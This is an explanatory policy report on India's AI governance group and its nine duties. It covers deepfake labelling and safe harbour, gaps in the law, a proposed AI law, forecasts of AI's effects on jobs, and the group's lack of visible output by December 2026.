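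MeitY's advisories set out what the ministry expects of online platforms, but platforms could contest them or delay without consequence, as ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) reported. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva says platforms that complied did so to manage risk, because no provision made compliance a condition of safe harbour. MeitY still issues advisories, and in early December 2026 it called on platforms to share government takedown notices with the users affected, including the alleged violation, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026).

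In March 2026 MeitY proposed to make such documents binding. Its draft rule would require intermediaries to comply with the ministry's advisories, guidelines, codes of practice and similar instructions about their due diligence duties, or risk losing safe harbour. According to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026), each instruction would have to be in writing, state its legal basis and scope, and be consistent with the IT Act.

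SFLC.in objects that the ministry can issue advisories without the democratic process that applies to rules, and without having to publish them. Human Rights Watch sees the proposal as part of an expansion of online censorship. The draft's safeguards partly address these concerns, because a platform could challenge an instruction that went beyond the Act. But it would risk its safe harbour during the challenge, and many platforms would probably comply first. The rule was still a proposal in August, when an official told Hindustan Times that the ministry might bring it into force separately from the rest of the draft (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026).

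If MeitY adopts the rule, some of the AIGEG's guidelines could become binding, but only if the ministry issued them as its own instructions and they concerned intermediaries' duties under the IT rules. That could include guidance on labelling AI video, but not guidance on software that screens job applicants or anything addressed to an AI developer that is not an intermediary.

### A hypothetical unlabelled video

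Suppose a company offers an app that turns photographs into realistic video. A user uploads pictures of a school principal and makes a clip that appears to show her taking a bribe. The app does not label the clip, and the user posts it on a large social media platform.

The clip clearly meets the definition of synthetic media. It is less clear whether the company broke the labelling rule, because the rule applies only to intermediaries. In July 2026 the government told Parliament that an AI service's status depends on what the service does, as ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reported. AZB & Partners argue that most AI developers are not intermediaries, because they generate content instead of storing or transmitting it for someone else. MeitY evidently thinks some are, because it wrote duties for intermediaries that provide tools for making synthetic media. An app that hosts videos and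 lets users share them has a stronger claim to be an intermediary than one that only produces a file to download.

If the company is an intermediary, it loses safe harbour because the label is missing, which means it can no longer rely on section 79 to avoid liability for what its user made. This is not a fine, and the principal or a prosecutor would still have to show that the company had broken some other law, such as the law on defamation. The penalty therefore depends on the harm, and there might be none for an unlabelled clip of an imaginary beach holiday.

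If the company is not an intermediary, it has neither a labelling duty under these rules nor safe harbour. The principal could try to hold the company responsible for its own conduct. The company would reply that the user chose the pictures and asked for the bribe, and Indian law is not yet clear on how to divide the blame.

The social media platform is an intermediary under any interpretation of the law. Once a court or an authorised official flags the clip, the platform has three hours to take it down. The police could investigate the user if they can identify him. The Data Protection Board might eventually have a role if the company had kept the principal's photographs to train its model. If the company had advertised that all its videos carry a label, the Central Consumer Protection Authority could act on the false claim.

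The principal could also ask a court for an order against the clip. IAPP reported that in April 2026 the Bombay High Court indicated it would order the removal of deepfakes of the actor Kartik Aaryan, and the Delhi High Court barred the use of AI tools to exploit the name, image or voice of another actor, Allu Arjun. Courts can therefore act against deepfakes without an AI law. But both men are film stars protecting a valuable public image, and Aaryan was seeking 150 million rupees in damages. A school principal would have more trouble paying for such a case, and the clip could spread widely before a judge heard it.

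The AIGEG could ask MeitY to publish examples of which video apps count as intermediaries, so that companies know before launch whether they must add labels. It could also ask the home ministry how often the police trace the people who make such clips. But if the IT Act's definition of an intermediary does not cover an app, only an amendment can extend it, and identifying the need for one is part of duty 5.

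### Duty 5 and the gaps in the law

MeitY's drafting committee wanted India to regulate how people use AI rather than the underlying technology. It argued that many AI harms are already illegal, whatever tool the wrongdoer uses. Someone who impersonates another person to commit fraud breaks the same law with a deepfake as with a forged letter. The committee therefore favored better enforcement of existing laws, with targeted amendments, over a separate AI law.

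It also conceded an "urgent need" for a comprehensive review of the law, and named several gaps:

- **The IT Act's categories.** The definition of an intermediary is broad enough to include search engines and cyber cafes, but it does not fit systems that generate content themselves. The committee wanted Parliament to amend the Act to set out the roles and liability of those who develop, deploy and use AI.
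- **Data protection.** The committee could not say how far the exceptions for research and "legitimate use" cover AI development.
- **Copyright.** It favoured an exception that would let developers analyse protected works in bulk, with protection for the owners. The commerce ministry's later working paper proposed royalties instead.
- **Prenatal testing.** An Act bans tests to determine the sex of a foetus, because some parents use them to abort girls. AI that reads medical scans could reveal the sex, and the committee wanted the Act reviewed with that in mind.
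- **AI agents.** Systems that act on their own or work with one another may require a new approach to regulation.

The first gap weakens the committee's argument most, because the committee relied mainly on the IT Act to address deepfakes. If the Act does not clearly cover the companies whose tools make deepfakes, existing law deals well with the people who post them and the platforms that host them, but poorly with the toolmakers.

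Hiring software raises another problem, which the committee did not discuss. Its annex lists four laws against discrimination by AI recruitment tools. They protect disabled people, transgender people, and members of castes and tribes that have suffered historic discrimination, and they require equal treatment of men and women in pay and recruitment. The list is only illustrative, but none of the four laws deals generally with religion or age. If a private employer's software rejected Muslim applicants or everyone over fifty, it is not obvious which of these laws they could use. A study under duty 5 should look for gaps like this, because they would exist even without AI.

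The Guidelines propose analysing gaps in the law in the short term, amending existing laws in the medium term and drafting new ones in the long term. Duty 5 covers the analysis. Officials have since moved faster than that. In July 2026 Krishnan said existing law had been adequate for initial concerns such as deepfakes but that the time had probably come for separate legislation, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). Vaishnaw made the same case in October. As convener, Krishnan can ask the group to test that view against the gaps listed in the Guidelines. Some, such as the one in the prenatal testing law, need only a short amendment to one Act. Others, such as how to divide liability between developers and deployers, affect many sectors and are a better reason for a general law.

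### What the parliamentary committee recommended

Two weeks before MeitY signed the memorandum, the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, made up of MPs from both Houses of Parliament, had also suggested considering a new law. Its report, *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), reached Parliament on 30 March. The committee, chaired by Nishikant Dubey, had taken evidence from MeitY and more than a dozen other ministries and agencies since January 2025.

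Most of its 29 numbered observations describe a ministry's AI projects and ask for an update. On the law, it made four main recommendations:

1. The government should explore a comprehensive law to prevent the misuse of AI.
2. It should also consider age restrictions for certain platforms.
3. Parliament should soon pass the Digital India Act, which the home ministry said the government was drafting to replace the IT Act.
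4. MeitY should speed up its draft rules on synthetic media.

The last recommendation was out of date, because the rules had already been in force for more than five weeks. The first is cautiously worded, and the committee's main argument for it was that several other countries had passed binding laws. The committee named financial fraud, intimidation and deepfakes as the misuses to prevent, but did not identify any misuse that Indian law fails to cover.

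The home ministry's evidence pointed more towards enforcement. The ministry listed existing offences that cover identity theft, impersonation and online obscenity, and said AI lets criminals write phishing emails, clone voices and build fake banking apps with little effort. It also said AI-generated images of child abuse are harder to detect by traditional methods. A new offence would not by itself help the police find the people responsible. A comprehensive law could help by requiring developers to build safeguards into their products before anyone misuses them, but the committee did not say whether it had that in mind.

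Replacing the IT Act could matter more than a law on misuse. A new Act could define the duties of AI developers directly, so companies like the one in the example would no longer have to argue over whether they are intermediaries.

The committee did not propose a new regulator. It wanted MeitY to deliver AI governance through "an ecosystem of critical functions", including standard-setting, stringent monitoring, transparency and accountability. It also asked the ministry to report on how it was protecting citizens while promoting innovation. This proposal is compatible with the AIGEG but does not specify who should do the monitoring.

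The government can reject any of these recommendations, but it has to account for them, because the committee reviews what ministries have done in response to its reports. MPs can use that review to ask MeitY what became of the proposed AI law and whether the AIGEG has studied the need for one.

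## What must it do about jobs and the pace of AI use?

Under duties 7, 8 and 9, the group must draw up a ten-year roadmap of AI's effects on jobs, sort uses of AI by how ready India is for them, and plan for the workers who lose out. These tasks depend on forecasts, and there is still little evidence on how AI affects Indian jobs. So far, it suggests slower entry-level hiring in the IT industry, without mass layoffs.

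### Duty 7: the ten-year roadmap

The roadmap must cover which jobs AI will affect, where the effects will concentrate, and how much work AI will automate or augment. AI automates work when it does a task a person used to do, and augments work when it helps a person do a task faster or better.

Most jobs contain many tasks, so AI can replace some work and assist with other work in the same workplace. NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) gives the example of a first-line IT support agent in Chennai who sorts requests, sets up accounts and fixes connections. AI can already do all of these tasks. More senior support engineers handle harder problems, and AI mostly helps them. IANS's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026) reports that researchers at IIT Madras draw a similar line between jobs where AI does most of the work and a person checks it, and jobs where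 the person leads and uses AI as a tool.

Augmentation can also reduce employment. If ten agents with AI can do the work of fifteen, their employer needs fewer agents unless it finds more customers. The roadmap will therefore need forecasts of demand as well as lists of tasks.

India already has some of the necessary data. Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *India's Jobs in Transition*, matched the government's Periodic Labour Force Survey to two indices that score occupations by their "exposure" to AI, meaning how much of the work AI can do or speed up.

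| Part of the roadmap | What the data show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs affected | Most exposed: software, finance and accounting jobs. Least exposed: construction labourers and cleaners | Companies' own plans for hiring and AI |
| Where effects concentrate | Most exposed: Maharashtra, Karnataka, Telangana, Goa and Kerala. Among the least: Bihar, Jharkhand, Chhattisgarh and Uttar Pradesh | Figures for cities and districts |
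| Automation and augmentation | Very little | A survey of the tasks Indian workers do and how they use AI |

The last and most serious gap is that a high exposure score does not show whether AI will replace a worker or make the worker more productive. The indices also rely on an American database of job tasks, though the same job can involve different work in India. Ahmed and colleagues want an Indian survey of tasks to fill the gap. The statistics ministry, which runs the labour survey, would be the obvious body to conduct it, but it has no seat on the group.

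### What the evidence shows so far

India's IT industry is the best place to look for early effects, because it does much of the coding and routine office work that AI handles well. But it employs only around six million people, about 1% of the workforce, according to The Economist's *India's IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Unlikely To Cause Widespread Job Losses In India* reports that Goldman Sachs thinks widespread job losses are unlikely because so many Indians do physical work, though the bank sees a greater risk in IT and call centres.

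The most direct evidence on hiring comes from Mishra, Kedia and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Jobs*. Between November 2025 and January 2026 they surveyed 651 IT firms and offices in ten cities. Of these, 65% reported that they were hiring fewer people since adopting AI, and 24% that they were hiring more. The effect differed sharply by seniority:

| Level | Reported fewer staff over two years | Reported more staff |
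|---|---|---|
| Entry | 55% | 35% |
| Middle | 25% | 42% |
| Senior | 14% | 4% |

Total employment in the industry still grew despite slower hiring. Firms reported the strongest growth in demand for the occupations most exposed to AI, so the researchers concluded that AI mostly augments skilled technical work.

The survey data are consistent with automation as well as augmentation. Respondents named 1,928 divisions as the ones AI had affected most, and 38% of those had produced more with a smaller team. The survey recorded the direction of changes but not their size. IT revenue growth had already slowed after the pandemic, which may explain some of the fall in hiring. OpenAI, which has an interest in reassuring findings, supported the study.

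*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026) helps to separate the effect of AI from the general slowdown by comparing the accounts of 13 listed IT companies over the financial years 2010 to 2025. After 2022, annual net hiring at the more exposed companies fell from 8.3% to 3.1%, while less exposed engineering firms stayed near 7.7%. An industry-wide slowdown would not explain that difference. But the sample is small, and the estimated effect was statistically significant only when the analysis left out the weaker data.

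The national figures look better for workers. Ahmed and colleagues found that between 2018 and 2025 India added about 2.4 million software, database and network professionals in paid employment, even though these jobs are among the most exposed to AI. Employment grew most in the least exposed jobs, grew modestly in the most exposed and barely changed in between. But the comparison starts four years before ChatGPT's release, so growth in the earlier years could hide a recent fall in hiring.

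NITI Aayog has published the best-known forecast, which it prepared with the consultancy BCG and Nasscom.

| Workforce | 2023 | 2031, if India fails to adapt | 2031, if it adapts well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 7.5 to 8 million | 6 million | 10 million |
| Customer service | 2 to 2.5 million | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |

The technology forecast assumes that the IT services industry will grow by 3% to 9% a year and that the price clients pay per full-time worker will rise by 5% to 8%. Companies would need almost 5% fewer workers each year if the industry grew by 3% and the price rose by 8%, but almost 4% more if the industry grew by 9% and the price rose by 5%. The forecast is therefore more useful for showing how uncertain the future is than as a policy target.

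In its foreword, Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog writes of "up to 4 million new opportunities", but that figure matches the gap between the two scenarios. The good scenario would add only 2 to 2.5 million technology jobs to the 2023 total.

The roadmap should track entry-level hiring first. Both the survey and the forecast point to trouble at that level, and a fall in hiring shows up there before anyone is dismissed. The IIT Madras researchers warn that AI could change junior employees' responsibilities even if they keep their jobs, according to Webindia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026). Beginners have usually learned by doing routine work. If AI takes over that work, companies will need another way to train the mid-level staff they still want.

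### Duty 8: deploy, pilot or defer

Under duty 8, the group must classify uses of AI by four tests of readiness: the availability of data, skills, legal frameworks and the "capacity for labour adjustment". MeitY did not define the last test. It presumably means how easily affected workers could find other work or learn a new job.

Two hypothetical uses show how the tests might work. In the first, district hospitals without a radiologist use AI to flag possible tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and a doctor confirms each result. In the second, a company in Pune replaces most of the 1,000 people who answer calls about orders and refunds with an AI voice agent.

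| Test | X-ray screening aid | Call-centre automation |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Mixed. Developers need labelled scans from Indian patients, including scans from old machines | Strong. The company has years of recorded calls |
| Skills | Mixed. Doctors must learn when to distrust the tool | Fairly strong. A small technical team can run it, but the remaining agents must handle harder calls |
| Law | Mixed. It is unclear how the hospital and developer would share the blame for a missed case | Fairly strong. Consumer and data protection law cover most problems |
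| Labour adjustment | Strong. The tool fills a shortage and replaces almost nobody | Weak. Hundreds of people in one city would need new work at once |

"Pilot" is a sensible label for the X-ray aid because a trial in a few hospitals would produce the missing data and show how often doctors wrongly accept the tool's answer. The call centre is harder to label because it does well on three tests and badly on the fourth.

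The memorandum doesn't specify how to combine the tests, and MeitY set no weights or minimum scores, so the choice of method could decide the result. Suppose officials score each test out of ten, with labour adjustment last, and give the X-ray aid 5, 5, 5 and 9 and the call centre 9, 7, 7 and 2. The averages are 6 and 6.25, so the two uses would probably get the same label. If officials doubled the weight of labour adjustment, the X-ray aid would lead by 6.6 to 5.4. If they judged each use by its weakest test, the call centre would score only 2 and they would almost certainly defer it.

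The tests also measure only readiness, so a trivial product could pass all four, and an X-ray aid would get no credit for the many lives it could save. The group could consider benefits under duty 4, which covers beneficial uses of AI.

The right label also depends on how officials define a use. "AI in call centres" could mean software that suggests answers to a human agent, or software that replaces the agent. NITI Aayog cites Stanford research in which AI help made support staff more productive and more likely to stay, with no job cuts. It also cites the payments company Klarna, which began rehiring people after relying on chatbots lowered the quality of its service. The group could reasonably label the first use "deploy" and the second "pilot" or "defer", so a single label for both would be of little use.

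### Could "defer" bind a private company?

The label by itself would not stop a company from automating, because it would have no more legal force than the group's other guidance. The Pune company could still go ahead after the government had deferred call-centre automation. Labour law can require an employer to give notice and compensation to staff it dismisses, but it does not require the employer to replace those who leave.

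The government could give the label some practical force through money and access. The finance ministry's Economic Survey 2025-26 calls access the State's most effective lever in a passage on data policy. It proposes tying government datasets, public contracts and places in national AI programmes to a company's compliance with its obligations. The group could recommend the same for duty 8, so that a company with a deferred product could not sell it to a ministry or train it on IndiaAI's chips.

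A regulator could go further by writing the label into its own rules. The Reserve Bank, for instance, could tell banks not to use a certain kind of AI for lending. Ministers can also act as employers, so Vaishnaw could postpone a use of AI on the railways without a new law.

These methods would work much better on the X-ray aid than on the call centre. Public hospitals depend on government money and approval, though most answer to state governments rather than MeitY. A call centre that serves a foreign retailer may need only the ordinary right to do business from the Indian government. "Defer" is therefore weakest in exported services, where the risk to jobs is greatest.

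### Duty 9: planning for workers in advance

Duty 9 requires the group to assess AI's effects on the labour market before they happen. But companies do not have to tell the government when they plan to replace staff with AI, and MeitY's memorandum gave the group no way to find out. The group would have to rely on voluntary information from employers, early signs such as job advertisements, and trials under duty 8. For example, a company that pilots a call-centre system could agree to report how many workers it moved, retrained or dismissed.

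The plans must also allow for informal workers, who generally lack a written contract, paid leave or social security. Many work for themselves or for a very small business. In the official labour survey for 2025, 56.2% of workers were self-employed and only 23.6% had a regular wage or salary, according to Vision IAS's *Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS) Annual Report, 2025* (2026). Agriculture employed 43% of workers.

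Even the number of informal workers is uncertain. NITI Aayog's *Roadmap On AI for Inclusive Societal Development* (2025) puts it at 490 million, while its jobs roadmap from the same month puts the informal sector at about 400 million.

This makes harm difficult to see. When a large IT company dismisses staff, its payroll shrinks and the staff may register for help. A freelance typist who loses customers to a chatbot is not dismissed, but may work longer hours for less or start selling vegetables, and the survey will still count the typist as employed. India's unemployment rate of 3.1% is therefore a poor guide to such losses. Earnings would be a better guide, but Ahmed and colleagues point out that the survey does not clearly separate a self-employed person's pay from business profits.

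Self-employed workers are also harder to help. A formal employer can give notice, pay compensation and let staff train during working hours. A self-employed worker has no such employer and loses income while training. In non-farm work, people who run a business without paid staff earn an average of 427 rupees a day, so they may not be able to afford the lost income even if a course is free. A transition plan for them would probably need cash support as well as training.

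AI may affect many informal workers indirectly. If the Pune call centre closed, its drivers, canteen staff and nearby food stalls would lose income too. An exposure index would rate their work as safe, because AI cannot drive the staff bus or cook lunch. A plan that covered only the 1,000 agents would leave out these workers.

Some agents could learn to supervise the AI or handle difficult complaints, but there would be far fewer than 1,000 of these jobs. AI skills do not yet open up many other office jobs either. The Federal cites a World Bank finding that only 5.8% of India's white-collar job listings require them. The Economic Survey 2025-26 suggested understaffed occupations outside the office, such as nursing, care for the elderly and advanced electrical work. These jobs are harder for AI to do, but they take years to learn and an agent may not want them. Only 4.2% of people in the labour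 survey had vocational training, so India would have to build much of the training system first.

States need different plans. Karnataka and Maharashtra have many jobs exposed to AI and need help for people who lose them. Poorer states with more farming and manual work may be in greater danger of missing the benefits of AI than of losing jobs to it. *Interactions of Artificial Intelligence with India's Labour Market*, a paper from the research institute ICRIER, similarly concludes that industries with many workers and low productivity face a limited risk of displacement for now, but that their workers may not share in the gains from AI. A plan for rural Bihar might therefore focus on getting useful tools to farmers. The states also depend on one another, because a migrant who loses work in Bengaluru may stop sending money home to Bihar.

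The group has no budget for such plans, and the labour ministry, which would be central to them, has no seat.

### Should India slow down?

The main reason to pace adoption is that workers and training systems adjust more slowly than software. Ahmed and colleagues found that medium-skill jobs grew slowly between 2018 and 2025, so a clerk who lost a job to AI might have to take manual work. The extra pay that non-farm employees earned for finishing secondary school also fell by 9 percentage points. Employers are not making up for this with training, since only 4% of the IT firms surveyed by Mishra and colleagues had trained more than half of their staff in AI.

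The finance ministry's economists add that India benefits from starting late because it can see which investments fail elsewhere and avoid commitments that are hard to reverse. This is a good argument against copying expensive foreign projects, such as building ever larger models, but a weaker one for delaying the use of cheap, proven tools in Indian offices.

The main argument against delaying AI use is competition. India sells much of its IT and call-centre work to foreign companies, which can buy AI directly if Indian suppliers are slow to offer it. NITI Aayog lists competition from AI-based firms in the client's own country among the main threats to Indian jobs. Delaying AI tools that can bring work to India would not protect jobs either. For example, software that translates speech or softens accents lets Indian agents serve customers whom companies once served from closer to home.

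NITI Aayog also warns that delay would cause "irreversible job losses", but it makes this warning to argue for a national programme to teach AI skills, so the warning supports faster training more than faster adoption. None of these studies measures what India would lose by deferring a particular use of AI for a year or two, or how many jobs the delay would save.

Pacing therefore makes most sense where the government is the buyer or employer, or where a regulator already controls the use. In those cases a delay can be enforced, and India is less likely to lose customers abroad. In export industries the group would do better to accept rapid adoption and focus on duty 9, starting with the graduates whom IT companies no longer hire. Even in the public sector, a delay helps workers only if someone uses the time to train them. The memorandum does not require the group to attach a training plan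 to a "defer" label or to review the label by a certain date.

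## Has the group used its mandate since April 2026?

By early December 2026, almost eight months after MeitY set up the AIGEG, there was no known public record of the group holding a meeting, issuing guidelines, classifying a use of AI, or producing a roadmap or labour assessment. The government worked on AI in those months and began preparing for a possible AI law, but the available accounts credit that work to MeitY or individual regulators. The group may still have met privately, since MeitY's memorandum does not require it to announce meetings or publish anything.

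### What the public record contains

AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026) covers measures up to 1 July, including drafts and non-binding advisories. It lists documents from MeitY, the computer emergency team CERT-In, the Competition Commission, SEBI and the Reserve Bank, but none from the AIGEG. This is only moderate evidence that the group has not used its mandate, because the tracker does not cover meetings. It also omits the Reserve Bank's June draft on model risk, so it could have missed a document from the group.

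In Parliament on 27 July, Praniti Shinde, a member of the lower house, asked the finance ministry whether the government was coordinating with the Reserve Bank and other regulators to harmonise their oversight of AI. Such coordination is very close to the group's first duty. Pankaj Chaudhary, the junior finance minister, replied that the government was "constantly engaging" with financial regulators. TaxGuru's *Government Issues AI Governance Framework for Financial Sector* (2026) gives the full text, in which he cited the FREE-AI report, MeitY's Guidelines, two CERT-In documents and the banking association's meetings with its members, but did not mention the AIGEG.

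The reply came from the Department of Financial Services, which has no seat on the group. The group's two members from the finance ministry work elsewhere in the ministry, so the officials who drafted the reply may not have known what the group was doing. But if the group had been the main forum for coordinating AI policy in finance, they would probably have known.

The expert committee, TPEC, has been equally quiet. When MeitY announced it in April, Tech Observer noted that the ministry had not yet announced the committee's first meetings or priorities. No later announcement is known.

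A member of Parliament could settle the matter by asking MeitY how often the group has met. A citizen could also request the minutes under the Right to Information Act, 2005, but officials might argue that the Act's exemption for Cabinet papers covers some of the group's records.

### An early test: AI and cyber attacks

By the spring of 2026, new AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos had become good at finding software flaws that attackers could use against banks, hospitals or telecoms networks. The group was well suited to help the government with this problem because its members included the telecoms department and the National Security Council Secretariat, which coordinates cyber security.

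The public response came from agencies that were already responsible for such risks. CERT-In, which is part of MeitY, issued an advisory on 26 April, thirteen days after the date of the memorandum. On 5 May SEBI told firms in the securities markets to strengthen their defences and created a task force, cyber-suraksha.ai, to examine the risks. CERT-In published a detailed blueprint on 25 May. According to AZB & Partners, the blueprint advises organisations to fix critical flaws within hours, keep an inventory of their AI systems and prepare for deepfake impersonation.

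None of the available accounts credits the AIGEG with any part of this. A new committee could hardly have produced technical advice in two weeks, and CERT-In did not need its permission. The episode also shows that existing agencies can do a lot without the group. CERT-In can advise every sector, and a regulator such as SEBI can tie that advice to security audits its firms must already carry out. The group would have been more useful afterwards, for example in checking whether sectors with weaker regulators had followed the advice, but there is no public sign that it did so.

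On 3 June the Supreme Court published draft regulations on the use of AI in courts, which would create a permanent body to govern that use and require annual audits. This task was outside the AIGEG's mandate because the group has no authority over judges.

### What officials planned in April

The fullest account of the group's intentions comes from anonymous officials, who told Aryan soon after the group was created that it was expected to push for a single legal framework. The framework would cover every company offering AI services in India, including developers of language models and chatbots. One official argued that AI posed challenges that the rules for internet companies were not meant to address.

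Officials also wanted "regulatory sandboxes", which normally let a company test a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Aryan's report describes them as something AI products "must not overstep", which sounds more like a set of limits. The officials may have meant both, but the report does not explain how a sandbox would work or who would run it.

The rest of the plan was to concentrate AI funding on a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education, and to retrain people whose jobs AI might eliminate. Vision IAS's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* (2026), a summary dated 21 April, adds that officials intended to consult industry groups and companies about retraining. The Mainstream's *Govt moves toward legal framework for regulating AI companies and tech oversight* reports that concern about advanced language models and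 automation tools had made coordination more urgent.

Another official was much more cautious at about the same time. *Govt keeps options open for future AI legislation*, a news report reposted by Infinity Compliance, cites an unnamed MeitY official as saying that the government saw no need yet for a dedicated law because AI in India was still at an early stage. The official did not rule out a law later.

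The two accounts are consistent if the "legal framework" in the first meant a single set of rules under existing Acts. Alternatively, officials may have disagreed, or MeitY may not have decided. In any of these cases, the first account is weak evidence that the group had an agreed programme.

The cautious official also said of the AIGEG and TPEC, "Their role is only to advise the government." That is correct in that neither body has statutory powers, but under the memorandum the AIGEG is also supposed to issue guidelines and oversee national initiatives. If MeitY sees the group purely as an adviser, the group's silence is less surprising, because it may be advising ministers privately.

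By December, only the legal framework among these plans had visibly advanced, and it did so as a MeitY project. There was no publicly known sandbox, list of funded uses or consultation on affected jobs. The funding plan was not yet late, since officials wanted results within 12 to 18 months, that is, between April and October 2027.

### The turn towards a law

In December 2025 the government said India did not need a "horizontal" AI law, one that covers all sectors, "at this stage". In a statement to the upper house on 19 December, it described its approach as "techno-legal", combining legal and technical safeguards, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). ANI reported that the government said the Guidelines created no new audits, appeals or oversight bodies.

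That position changed over the following summer. In June 2026, Vaishnaw said that Parliament had passed the IT Act long before the rise of AI and that India might need a new legal framework. His Secretary, S. Krishnan, called for separate legislation at a cyber security conference on 3 July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Mulls Separate AI Regulation* (2026).

Two reports in Business Standard's Hindi edition described what the law might contain. Anshu (2026) reported on 23 June that the government planned a risk framework for AI companies and might introduce a bill before the end of the year. The framework would give the central government legal authority to hold someone accountable when an AI tool broke the rules. A month later, Ojha (2026), in *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी!*, reported that companies might have to follow the framework when launching new AI services in India, and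 that the government was also considering changes to safe harbour and rights over data.

These changes would depart substantially from the Guidelines' largely voluntary approach. A compulsory risk framework would put legal duties directly on AI developers, including those the IT Act does not clearly cover.

Krishnan gave one reason for the change in an interview reported by Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). He said the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation but was now controlling access to some advanced models. He wanted a "well-calibrated set of rules" that AI platforms would have to follow but would not stifle innovation.

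The government introduced no AI bill that summer. The 12 bills introduced in Parliament's monsoon session, which ended on 13 August, covered other subjects, including cheating in public examinations, according to PRS Legislative Research (2026). In October the government was still preparing to consult the public.

On 8 October, at the launch of a World Bank report in Delhi, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days. According to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026), the paper would form the basis for India's AI regulations and cover safety, security, skills and inclusion. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* adds psychological risks to the list.

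Vaishnaw argued that a law alone could not regulate AI and that industry would have to do most of the work. Two weeks later, on 23 October, he told another conference that AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation. The statements are compatible, since a law could require technical safeguards and let companies work out the details. EconoTimes noted that he did not explain what had changed since December 2025, and he gave no new date for the paper beyond "the coming weeks".

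The paper was due by about 7 November. On 6 December Hindustan Times reported that it was delayed and that MeitY had cited developments in advanced AI models. That is a reasonable cause for revising a draft, particularly one about safety, but a poor reason to wait much longer, because models will keep changing and a consultation is a good way to find out which changes matter. The delay also makes a bill in 2026 very unlikely, since the government would have less than four weeks to publish the paper, collect responses, draft the bill and get the Cabinet's approval.

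### Who did this work?

The public evidence suggests that MeitY is handling the paper and any new rules. When Vaishnaw promised the paper, he said he would "request the department" to produce it, according to IANS. Asked in July when new rules might appear, Krishnan said that "as a ministry, at an official level" his staff could prepare draft legislation, but that he could not comment on its timing. MeitY also gave the explanation for the delay.

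None of the available reports credits the AIGEG with the consultation paper, and Business Standard's article on the promise mentions the group only as background. Vaishnaw chairs the group and Krishnan convenes it, so what they do as minister and Secretary could be mistaken for the group's work.

MeitY would have had to do the drafting anyway, because it administers the IT Act and the group has no staff. Under duty 5, the group should have contributed earlier by studying AI's risks and the gaps in existing law. MeitY could then have used the study to decide whether it needed a general law or a few amendments. The group may have done such a study, but neither Vaishnaw nor Krishnan is known to have cited one when arguing for a law.

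TPEC's role is just as unclear. One of its tasks under MeitY's memorandum is to identify gaps in regulation, and Krishnan could have consulted its members informally at any time. Three of its five members besides Krishnan represent industry associations. The consultation paper could resolve this by naming the bodies that helped prepare it.

### The nine duties in December 2026

Other public bodies have done work since April that falls within several of the group's duties.

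| Duty | Known output from the group | Related work by others since April |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coordinate policy | None | CERT-In and SEBI responded to AI-assisted cyber attacks |
| 2. Issue guidelines on firms' compliance | None | Reserve Bank drafted guidance on lenders' models in June and issued the final version on 3 December; MeitY revised its draft rule on advisories |
| 3. Oversee national initiatives | None | MeitY launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training |
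| 4. Promote responsible innovation | None | Government sought another 10,000 GPUs |
| 5. Study risks and legal gaps | None | MeitY worked on its consultation paper |
| 6. Develop India's position | None | Vaishnaw urged leading AI countries to agree on principles for evaluating AI |
| 7. Draw up a ten-year roadmap | None | None known |
| 8. Sort uses of AI | None | Government planned a list of approved AI suppliers |
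| 9. Assess effects on the labour market | None | Vaishnaw promised that the consultation paper would cover skills |

On 8 October, Vaishnaw announced plans for GPUs and suppliers that show how the government could promote AI without the group. Of the 10,000 GPUs, the government would take 3,000 for itself and open the other 7,000 to bidding by companies. It would also guarantee use of the GPUs for up to five years, so that the companies supplying them could count on an income. Only companies on the approved list could bid for AI projects in central and state government departments.

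The supplier list is the closest thing to duty 8, which is for the group to sort uses of AI, but the list would sort companies. A reliable company on it could still propose a use that the workforce was not ready for. Departments could combine the two by buying only from approved companies and only for uses that the group had labelled "deploy" or "pilot". There is no sign that the government plans to link them.

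The group could coordinate ministries, study legal gaps or settle a negotiating position in private, so the lack of visible output is weak evidence about whether it has carried out duties 1, 5 and 6. But guidelines under duty 2 have to reach companies to have any effect. Duty 7 requires the group to work with industry and others, and a serious consultation with employers and unions would probably have attracted some publicity. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the group has not issued general guidelines to companies or consulted widely on the roadmap.

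Eight months is a short time to produce a ten-year plan, although the Reserve Bank's FREE-AI committee finished its report in about that long. That committee had one subject and the backing of a regulator, while the AIGEG has nine duties and no staff of its own. The group could still have published something smaller by December, such as a definition of "capacity for labour adjustment" or a list of the first uses it intended to classify. The delay matters most for the three duties on jobs, because no other part of the government is visibly doing that work.
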